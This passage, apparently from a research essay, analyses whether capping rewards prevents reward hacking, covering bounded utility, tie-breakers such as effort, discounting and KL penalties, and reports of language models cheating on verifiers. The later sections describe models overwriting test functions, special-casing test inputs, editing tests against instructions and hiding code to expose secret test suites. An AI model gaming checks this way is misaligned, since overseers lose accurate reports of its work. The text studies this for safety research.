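Arntzenius and colleagues instead argue that an agent can find each bet favourable without finding the whole set favourable. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She is better off taking any given piece than leaving it, whichever others she takes, but she should obviously not take them all. An agent that decides on all of Ivan's bets at once should likewise compare whole packages, and taking none is better than taking every one. If the offers come one at a time, an agent that can't commit itself in advance may still be ruined, but they attribute this to its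 inability to commit, not to irrationality.

They also show that infinite sets of bets cause trouble even without unbounded utility. Ivan could split each bet into many small ones, each risking $1 for a possible gain of more than $2, and offer each to a different person. All of these people would accept even if their utility were bounded, and Ivan would still be sure of his dollar.

This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the agent still gambles, and that is a problem for a designer who worries about long shots, even if taking them is rational. On their account, any finite number of Ivan's bets is better than none, and an agent that takes ten will lose 511 times in 512.

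### De Blanc's theorems

Peter de Blanc's two theorems concern idealised agents that consider every hypothesis a computer program can express. Such an agent starts from an algorithmic prior, which gives each hypothesis some positive probability and usually gives less to those that need longer programs. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) models the environment as an unknown function that returns a whole number for every whole number the agent enters. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results. De Blanc assumes that a program could calculate a positive lower limit for the probability of each such function, and that the agent's utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as some unbounded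 computable function. He proves that the expected utility of any untried input then fails to converge, meaning that the sum over hypotheses never settles on a number.

The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. For example, a few extra symbols turn a program that prints 10^10 into one that prints 10^(10^10). De Blanc takes the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for the untried input. As x grows, this record exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each record, he constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed and then yields an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the record. The lower limit on the hypotheses' probabilities is computable, so the utility is infinitely often larger than 1 divided by the probability. Infinitely many terms of the expected utility sum are therefore at least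 1 in absolute value, so the sum cannot converge. Bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

The second theorem, from *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), covers an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. If a computable procedure can find sequences of ever higher utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a computable procedure can also find sequences of ever lower utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

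De Blanc calls the premise about perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. The premise is more natural for a reinforcement learner, which receives its reward as a signal. He lists several ways to avoid the problem, including a utility function that no program can compute and a smaller set of hypotheses, and says that bounding utility may be the simplest. A per-step cap combined with discounting would bound utility by limiting the return to c/(1 − γ). Discounting alone would not be enough, because a single step could still bring a reward of any size.

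The theorems do not describe existing systems, because none of these averages over every possible program. The theorems also depend on the prior. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines a universe that has exactly n planets with probability 1/2ⁿ, where each planet is worth one unit. Utility is then unbounded, but its expected value is 2. Another commenter replies that this requires a very strange prior that penalises large numbers just for being large.

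### The price of a bound

Critics of bounded utility ask where the bound should go. A commenter on the same post argues that a bound low enough to affect decisions looks like indifference to scale, while an astronomically high one makes no practical difference. The objection to a low bound is more troubling for someone describing their own values than for a designer, who has to choose many other training settings anyway. The objection to a high bound applies to both, because with a cap of a trillion, a one-in-a-million chance can still have an expected reward of a million.

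Arntzenius and colleagues regard an upper bound on utility as an ad hoc restriction. They imagine a man called Methuselah who would turn down a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but only an unbounded utility function can represent them.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the objection with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. With a cap of 1,000 years, an agent that maximises expected years makes three trades and refuses the fourth.

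Beckstead and Thomas use the story to show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently large. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls a similar view "fanaticism". On a timid theory, a tiny loss of probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the payoff, however large. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. If value has no upper limit, then for any probability p, some payoff is worth more than 1/p times the sure thing, so a chance p of that payoff is the better choice.

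Timidity has odd consequences near the bound. With a cap of 100, an agent prefers a 98.1% chance of 100 to a 98% chance of a billion. In Beckstead and Thomas's coin-toss example, one option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and the other gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the bound, the agent takes the first option to avoid the extra second of misery.

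A bounded agent's choices can also depend on things it cannot affect. Suppose an agent values all lives everywhere, and another galaxy may already contain enough good lives to reach the bound. If it does, creating more lives adds no value. The agent would therefore rather create a few lives in the unlikely case that the galaxy is empty than create a trillion times as many, with a trillion times the probability, if it is full. If the reward counts only the parcels in one warehouse, distant galaxies no longer affect the agent's choices, but its running total still does.

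A cap also doesn't rule out every strange gamble on a tiny chance. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose records show a long and happy past, with a slight chance that a conspiracy faked them. Suppose the cap is 100 and the records have a 0.001 probability of being false. The total value of history is 100 if they are true and 50 if they are false. A policy that would add 10 only if the records are true is worth nothing, because the total is already at the cap. A policy that would add 1 only if they are false has an expected value of 0.001, so the agent chooses it. A later section covers agents that keep working to make sure they have reached the cap.

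Lower bounds are harder to defend than upper ones. Beckstead and Thomas point out that additional years of a bad life do not seem less bad than earlier ones. An agent with a lower limit of −100 prefers a 49.9% chance of losing a billion to a 50% chance of losing 100, because it counts both losses as −100. Without the limit, the agent is again vulnerable to the mugger's threats.

### The price of having no bound

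Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has drawbacks that do not depend on expected utility theory. A reckless agent prefers a 1/2 chance of some payoff x₁ to a given sure payoff, a 1/4 chance of some larger x₂ to a sure x₁, a 1/8 chance of some x₃ to a sure x₂, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas combine these payoffs into one gamble that pays xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. The agent prefers this gamble to every prize it can pay, so whatever prize the agent wins, it would rather trade it for another ticket. Under a few further weak assumptions, a reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to every finite payoff.

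Other ways of avoiding recklessness either need a bound or have similar faults. Ordinary risk aversion works only if it is strong enough to bound utility. An agent that ignores outcomes in, say, the best and worst 0.001% of cases, except to break ties, would prefer saving one life with a probability just above the threshold to saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. Beckstead and Thomas do not claim to have found a satisfactory solution.

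The objection that a bounded agent gives up vast benefits for trivial improvements in its odds assumes that rewards above the bound measure something good. When a designer caps a proxy reward, however, an implausibly high reward may come from a buffer overflow or, if the reward is learned, from an unusually large error. In those cases, the designer loses little by treating a reward of a billion as 100. This argument does not apply to the lower limit, since a loss of a billion may be a real disaster.

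A cap gives this protection only against unlikely outcomes. With a cap of c, an exploit that succeeds with probability p can be worth up to p × c, which is close to c when p is close to 1. Suppose the cap is 100, honest work reaches it with probability 0.95, and tampering with the reward counter reaches it with probability 0.999. Honest work is then worth 95 and tampering 99.9, so the agent tampers. Lowering the cap to 50 changes the values to 47.5 and 49.95, so the agent still tampers.

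## How an agent chooses among behaviours that all reach the cap

If honest work and tampering reach the cap equally often, reward no longer settles the choice, and the agent's behaviour depends on something else.

All policies that reach the cap earn the same reward, so the agent's choice among them depends on something else, such as how much effort each takes or which one it discovered first. Much of the case against relying on caps concerns these tie-breakers, which usually have nothing to do with the designer's intentions. An agent that breaks ties by effort, for example, will take an unintended route to the cap if it is easier than the intended one.

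### How well the argument holds

The tie between behaviours that reach the cap is easiest to see with a pass/fail reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin study this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), using language models whose answers an automatic checker accepts or rejects. The expected reward is the probability that the checker accepts the model's answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Dymetman points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that if at least two answers pass, infinitely many policies earn the maximum, because the model can mix those answers in any proportion.

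Outside this simple case, exact ties are less common. Two policies tie only if they reach the cap equally often and, with discounting, equally quickly. The argument therefore works best when the routes to the cap are about equally reliable, because otherwise a small difference in reliability may outweigh the tie-breaker.

Skalse and colleagues showed that overlooking fine differences between roughly equivalent outcomes usually does not make a proxy reward unhackable. Their definition of hacking also excludes switches between policies with the same proxy return. An agent that switches between two policies that both reach the cap is therefore not hacking the proxy in this sense, even if it does much worse by the designer's standards.

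Skalse and colleagues were more optimistic about agents that choose from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem in corrected form: if the list meets a technical condition, every true reward has an informative proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. Such a proxy never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, so their rankings can differ only where one of them has a tie. If the tie is in the proxy, the agent needs another way to choose between the tied policies.

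When several behaviours all reach the cap, something has to break the tie, even if it is chance. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define idealised agents that break ties lexicographically, taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order. This rule makes the mathematics complete, but it has no connection with what a designer wants.

Designers can choose some tie-breakers themselves, which makes it easier to challenge the claim that tie-breakers ignore the designer's intent. Moya and colleagues prove a limit on what this choice can achieve without new information. Suppose a checker accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The training record contains the questions, the answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's own probabilities, and is the same whichever answer is correct. A rule that makes A more common and B rarer helps if A is correct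 and does harm if B is. No rule based on the training record alone can therefore guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also risking fewer correct ones. More data from the same checker will not help, though a designer may still pick a good rule by luck or from knowledge of the task.

Even if the rule for breaking ties doesn't depend on the designer's intent, the agent may do nothing wrong. Sometimes every way of reaching the cap is acceptable. If a sound proof checker tests whether a program has proved a given theorem, any proof it accepts will do, however strange. In other tasks, the intended behaviour also takes the least effort. A robot that can clean a table in less time than it takes to cover its camera has no reason to cover the camera.

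### Effort and the cleaning robot

Acting usually costs an agent something, such as energy, time or computation. Let λ be the charge for each unit of cost. The agent then maximises

E[min(R, c)] − λE[cost]

where R is the total reward, c is the cap and E stands for the expected value. Suppose the agent has finitely many policies, the highest expected capped reward exceeds the next highest by Δ, and costs lie between 0 and M. If λ is below Δ/M, the charges can change the comparison between two policies by less than Δ, so no policy with a lower capped reward can win. Among the policies that share the highest capped reward, the cheapest wins, because λ is still above 0. As λ goes to 0, the agent therefore picks the cheapest of the policies with the highest expected capped reward.

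Suppose the cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues describe earns 1 if its camera reports no mess at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise. Cleaning the office takes 10 units of effort and succeeds 99.5% of the time. Covering the lens takes 1 unit and works 95% of the time, because the cover sometimes falls off.

| Charge per unit of effort | Value of cleaning | Value of covering the lens | Robot's choice |
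|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.85 | Cover |
| 0.01 | 0.895 | 0.94 | Cover |
| 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.945 | Tie |
| 0.001 | 0.985 | 0.949 | Clean |

With a charge of 0.001, the robot cleans only because cleaning is more reliable. If it finds a better cover that works 99% of the time, covering is worth 0.989 and the robot stops cleaning. If covering works 99.5% of the time, the robot chooses it at any positive charge. A robot that behaves well can therefore start to cheat as its skills improve, even though its reward function stays the same.

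The size of the reward matters only relative to the charge for effort. If the robot earns 0.1 for a clean report instead of 1, and the charge stays at 0.001, cleaning is worth 0.0895 and covering 0.094. The robot then switches to covering the lens, because the extra reliability of cleaning no longer makes up for the extra effort.

A cap also doesn't help against other tricks that Amodei and colleagues mention, such as covering messes with something opaque or hiding from people so they can't report new ones. They trace such tricks to the fact that the designer wants a clean office but can only reward what the robot's sensors show. In principle, some reward based on the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it often depends on complicated long-term relationships and is too hard to use in practice.

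A cap on total reward restrains a robot that earns 1 for each mess it cleans up and makes new ones to earn more. If the office has three messes and the cap is 3, the robot has no reason to make another once it has cleaned them. But it may not clean those three. If a real mess takes 10 units of effort to clean, while spilling some water and wiping it up takes 2, the robot can reach the cap with three spills for 6 units and leave the office as dirty as it was. Three spills are still better than endless spilling, but the designer has to know roughly how many messes to expect, because with a cap of 10 the robot would make at least seven spills.

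*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) models the covered lens as tampering with the input to the reward function. In its grid world, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can also visit a square that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to its camera. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and it earns the most by filling all four with fakes before going to the goal area. The grid contains one real diamond, so a cap of 1 would remove the advantage of four fakes. One fake would still earn as much as the real diamond, and the agent might choose whichever took fewer steps.

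They also point out that an agent has less reason to tamper with its camera if it needs the same camera to navigate. If a cleaning robot that has covered its lens must spend 12 extra units of effort finding its charger blind, covering the lens takes 13 units in total, and cleaning becomes the easier and more reliable option. A separate camera on the wall would remove this deterrent, because the robot could cover that one and still see.

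### Discounting and the delusion box

Discounting favours whichever route reaches the cap sooner. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95 if it arrives after 5 steps and 0.61 if it arrives after 50. Suppose the robot needs 5 steps to cover its lens and 50 to clean the office, and effort carries no penalty. With the success rates above, covering the lens is worth 0.90 and cleaning is worth 0.60. The robot would still prefer covering the lens if that worked only 64% of the time.

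Discounting can therefore do much more than break ties. The robot prefers cleaning only when the discount factor is above a threshold just under 0.999. At 0.9999, cleaning is worth 0.99 and covering is worth 0.95.

A designer can reduce this pressure by capping the discounted return at a low level. With a cap of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, any success within 68 steps counts as 0.5, so the robot gains nothing by hurrying. Cleaning is then worth 0.4975 and covering 0.475, and the robot cleans as long as the penalty for effort is zero or very small.

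Ring and Orseau study a more general version of the covered lens called a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They consider a reinforcement learning agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 on each step and has already learned that such a box probably exists. The agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 on every step. Because the reward is already bounded, this case shows that a bound does not prevent tampering.

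Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, because it yields 1 whenever the box exists. Leaving the box alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, this threshold is 67%, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%. If honest work already earns 1 on every step, it earns as much as the box would and the threshold is 100%, so the argument no longer shows that the agent will use the box.

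Another of their agents prefers to reach the cap sooner, because it earns 1 once for reaching a goal and values that reward half as much for each step of delay. It judges success by its observations, so it can also earn the reward by using the box to fake them. If faking the observations takes 5 steps and reaching the goal takes 50, the agent uses the box as soon as it puts the probability that one exists above 2⁻⁴⁵, or about three in a hundred trillion.

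Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for predicting its observations would also use the box, because the box could make those observations trivially predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment, since the box would hide what it wants to learn. These arguments are informal and concern agents that no computer could run, but they support the premise that a bounded reward can leave an agent indifferent to the state of the world behind its observations.

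One proposed remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. A robot that knows it has covered its lens would then get no reward for the clear image. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach and concedes that it requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent with a bad model has worse problems anyway. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may be able to get reward by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

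### What training finds first

An agent that learns by trial and error can only reinforce behaviour it has already tried, so its route to the cap can depend on which one it discovers first. If the cleaning robot learns to cover its lens before it learns to clean, it earns 1 in 95% of episodes, and finding a better behaviour could raise its average reward by at most 0.05. The cap contributes to this problem because it prevents any later discovery from earning much more. Most of Metoyer's agents never learned their task once they could press a reset button, which shows how an easy source of bounded reward can interfere with learning.

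Moya and colleagues analyse how an early advantage can grow. They model training as gradient ascent, which continually adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, and they leave out the randomness of real training. They divide answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the checker accepts (H, for hacks) and rejected ones (N). Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers. Each group also has a vector s, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which shows how changes in the parameters would make that group more likely. They prove that q rises if and only if

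(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given vectors it grows with q, so training reinforces hacking more when the model already hacks more often. The first term depends on how the model generalises. It is positive if adjustments that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and negative if they favour correct answers over hacks.

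The condition simplifies if there is only one behaviour of each kind and each has its own adjustable parameter. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the share of hacks rises if it is above one half and falls if it is below. Suppose the model starts with 20% correct answers, 4% hacks and 76% rejected answers. Hacks make up 17% of accepted answers at first, but only about 4% by the time the checker accepts 90% of all answers, and their share continues to fall towards zero. If the starting probabilities of correct answers and hacks are swapped, the share of correct answers falls in the same way. In both cases, the behaviour that starts out more likely takes over almost completely, even though both earn the same reward.

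A neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so the first term can push in either direction, and the condition may hold at one point in training and fail at another. Moya and colleagues therefore don't predict that hacking must keep growing. Their analysis does show that behaviours with equal reward need not end up equally common. Chance differences at the start can grow large, which favours hacks when they are easier to stumble upon than correct answers.

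### The KL penalty

Developers who train language models often start from a model that already writes well and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, and the sum runs over all answers. Training then maximises E[r(y)] − βKL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

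The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Let p(y) = π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some rearranging shows that the objective equals

β log Z − βKL(π‖p)

The first part does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π = p. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β).

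For any two answers y and y′, this gives

π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × exp[(r(y) − r(y′))/β]

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the answers keep the odds they had in the reference policy. If one answer passes and the other fails, the factor is exp(1/β). As β goes to 0, this factor grows without limit and failing answers disappear. Dymetman proves that the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, which is the distribution one gets by sampling from the reference model and discarding every answer that fails.

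Suppose the reference policy solves a task honestly with probability 0.2, hides a failure from the checker with probability 0.04, and tampers with the checker with probability 0.001. All three behaviours earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

| Behaviour | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 20% | 38.4% | 81.3% | 83% |
| Hiding a failure | 4% | 7.7% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
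| Tampering | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Failing | 75.9% | 53.7% | 2.1% | 0% |

Under a KL penalty, the agent is most likely to reach the cap by whichever behaviour was already most likely before training, regardless of the effort it takes. Unlike a penalty on effort, which selects a single behaviour, the KL penalty keeps all the behaviours that reach the cap in their original proportions, so honest work remains five times as likely as hiding a failure. Hiding and tampering still both become about four times as common as they were before training.

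The KL penalty also discourages the model from dropping dishonest behaviour entirely. A policy that always worked honestly would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, from the reference policy, while the mixture in the last column has a divergence of only log(1/0.241), or 1.42. Both earn the full reward, so the mixture scores higher because its penalty is smaller. This supports the premise that tie-breakers don't depend on intent, although the mixture here is mostly honest because the reference policy was.

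On a harder task, the same rule can produce mostly dishonest behaviour. If the reference policy succeeds honestly only 0.2% of the time, but hides failures and tampers as often as before, the final policy is honest 4.7% of the time, hides failures 93% of the time and tampers 2.3% of the time. A KL penalty therefore helps least on tasks that the reference model can rarely do properly, which are also where developers have most to gain from further training.

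The cap still limits tampering. Suppose tampering lets the model set its own reward to 10. Without a cap, and with β at 0.2, the probability of tampering relative to honest work grows by a factor of e⁴⁵, so tampering takes almost all the probability despite starting at 0.1%. With a cap of 1, it ends at 0.4%. A cap and a KL penalty together can therefore keep a rare exploit rare, which neither would necessarily do alone. Quantilizers, described in a later section, use a similar idea.

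Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if each round of training reaches its optimum, k rounds with such resets give the same policy as a single round with β divided by k, so behaviours with equal reward would keep their original odds. In its experiments with a learned reward model, however, resets led to significantly higher true reward than a lower β did, so the result also depends on the path training takes.

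*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses GRPO, an algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Mroueh shows that with a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty, the probability of success settles above that of the reference policy. Success means passing the check, so the result covers hacks as well as honest solutions.

Dymetman also explains why real models may not keep the reference odds. The formula assumes that a model can represent any distribution over answers, but a language model produces one token at a time and may be unable to match the reference policy conditioned on passing. In his toy example, a model generates sequences of three symbols and passes if the first and last are the same. Nine sequences pass, but the model generates each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't directly use the first symbol to choose the last. With β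 at 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and with β at 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them.

This happens because a small β makes even a slight gain in the pass rate matter more than staying close to the reference policy, and the model can pass most reliably by repeating itself. Among tied behaviours, the model then settles on the one it can represent most easily. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and the prediction does not cover whether the surviving behaviour will be honest. There is some reason for concern, since one fixed trick that works on every task may be easier to represent than honest solutions that differ from task to task. Some developers also drop the KL penalty, so effort, speed and chance events in training decide between tied behaviours.

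### Breaking ties on purpose

A designer who knows that the reward has ties can add a term to break them. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this term can be arbitrarily small. If two actions are both optimal in some situation, then for any ε above 0, changing the reward function by at most ε at any point can make either action strictly better than the other.

The proof starts from the long-run value of each action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Xu raises the value of the chosen action by ε/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor, and then works backwards to find a reward function that produces the new values and differs from the original by at most ε. A change of ε in the reward can move the optimal values by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the values change gradually, but the best policy can switch abruptly to a completely different action.

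Xu applies this to language models that he calls "clever slackers". These models give correct answers but ignore instructions about format or length, or invent a justification for an answer they reached by a shortcut. If the reward depends only on the final answer, such behaviour gets the same reward as careful work. A small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for length can break the tie in favour of what the user wants.

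The same theorem also implies that a small error in the reward can break a tie the wrong way. It shows that a suitable change to the reward exists, but a designer still has to find it and make it large enough to outweigh other tie-breakers. If cleaning and covering the lens both succeed 99.5% of the time and each unit of effort lowers the reward by 0.001, covering the lens is ahead by 0.009, so a bonus for cleaning must be larger than 0.009. The designer also needs a separate way to measure whether the robot has earned the bonus. If the robot earns it for running its brushes, it can cover the lens, run the brushes over a clean patch of floor, and still collect the bonus.

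A penalty for side effects is another possible tie-breaker. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its way. Going around the vase would earn the same reward but take longer. A penalty for changing the environment would make the detour worthwhile, but a crude version that compares the room with its original state would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room instead with how it would look if the robot had remained passive, although "passive" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying something heavy.

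Independent checks supply information about correctness that the original reward lacks. Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct, and use the results to adjust training. This reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones in small simulated tasks and in an experiment with a language model.

Occasional inspections can change the cleaning robot's choice. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of effort, covering the lens was worth 0.94 and cleaning 0.895. Suppose someone inspects one episode in 20 at random, without warning, and the robot earns nothing if its lens is covered. Covering is then worth 0.8925, slightly less than cleaning. Inspections can be this rare only because the reward is capped. If tampering could yield a reward of 1,000, it would still be worth about 900 under the same inspections, and the robot would tamper.

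## Pass/fail rewards and test cheating in language models

Developers now train language models with rewards much like the cleaning robot's. The model writes a program or solves a maths problem, and a program called a verifier checks the result. The model receives 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with the recent progress of reasoning models. No useful reward could have a tighter bound. The model cannot gamble on a very large reward, and it gains nothing from passing twice. If a bound were enough to prevent reward hacking, we would expect models trained this way not to hack their rewards.

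The common training algorithm GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with positive scores more likely. If one answer in 16 passes, it scores about 3.9 and each failure scores about −0.26. If eight pass, the scores are 1 and −1. A rare pass on a hard problem therefore gets a much stronger push than one of many passes on an easy problem, whether or not the answer is honest. A reward of 10 for a pass instead of 1 gives the same scores, because the standard deviation also becomes ten times as large.

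If all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports a related difficulty in training a four-billion-parameter model. Rewards based only on the outcome saturated within a few steps, so the model had little to learn from in later training.

### Learning to cheat in training

*Steering RL Training* shows how quickly a model can learn to cheat when its reward is capped. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, for a maximum of 3.5. A function called run_tests() checked the answers. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could replace it by defining its own run_tests().

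Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, with 256 answers per training step, an attempt would appear about once every four steps. In every run, the model still found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models cheated 79% of the time on new problems, and another 14% of the time they gave a correct answer but replaced the checker anyway. Some replacement checkers tested nothing, while others tested a few easy cases or printed the results without ever reporting an error. Models trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

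In the previous section's simplest model of training, the behaviour that starts out more common takes over. Qwen3-4B could already solve about 20% of the training problems, so honest passes were initially about 200 times as common as cheating. Cheating still took over, probably because the same few lines of code work on every problem.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine a set of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The models could edit both the problem file and the test file. They earned a reward for passing the test and a basic reward for formatting, while the researchers separately checked whether they had solved the original problem. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the others got better at the arithmetic.

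The researchers then repeated the training with models that had not cheated, but first gave them about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several of the models learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated. The reward was the same with and without the examples, so its bound cannot explain why some models cheated and others did not.

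### Cheating in released models

Evaluations of finished models show what the models do when they can cheat, but not which part of their training taught them to do it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a test might require the answer 5 when the correct answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers. The researchers told the models to follow the written task and to stop if they found a faulty test, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions.

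GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9%.

Some of the models edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote special cases that recognised a test's input and returned the expected value, or counted how often a test called a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, to satisfy two contradictory tests. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) mention another known trick, ending the program early so that the grader records a pass.

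*Steering RL Training* avoided contradictory tests because they may confuse a model about which instruction to follow. But confusion can't explain all cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes cheating by OpenAI's o3 on ordinary tasks. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

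METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another set, HCAST. METR suggests reasons for the difference other than HCAST's scores, which are all capped at 1 and often pass/fail. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring code, which made the code easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

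The cap also made cheating harder to notice. On RE-Bench, METR could start by looking for suspiciously high scores. On HCAST, a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest solution, so METR had to use another language model to search the records for cheating. METR acknowledges that it may have missed some cases.

By June 2026, cheating could change the result of a whole evaluation. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95%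 confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The largest lies far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably, and the smallest depends on how much cheating METR detected. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

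Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one family of models, and a third that found the opposite.

### Why cheating pays

The earlier argument about ties concerned behaviours that reach the cap equally often. In these experiments, cheating often reaches the cap more reliably than honest attempts do, so its expected reward is higher.

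A pass/fail reward also gives nothing for partial success. Suppose a program has ten parts and the model gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only 11% of the time, so honest work has an expected reward of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a cheat that works half the time. If the reward were the fraction of parts that worked, it would still lie between 0 and 1, but the expected reward for honest work would be 0.8, higher than for this cheat. A cheat that works 95% of the time would still beat honest work.

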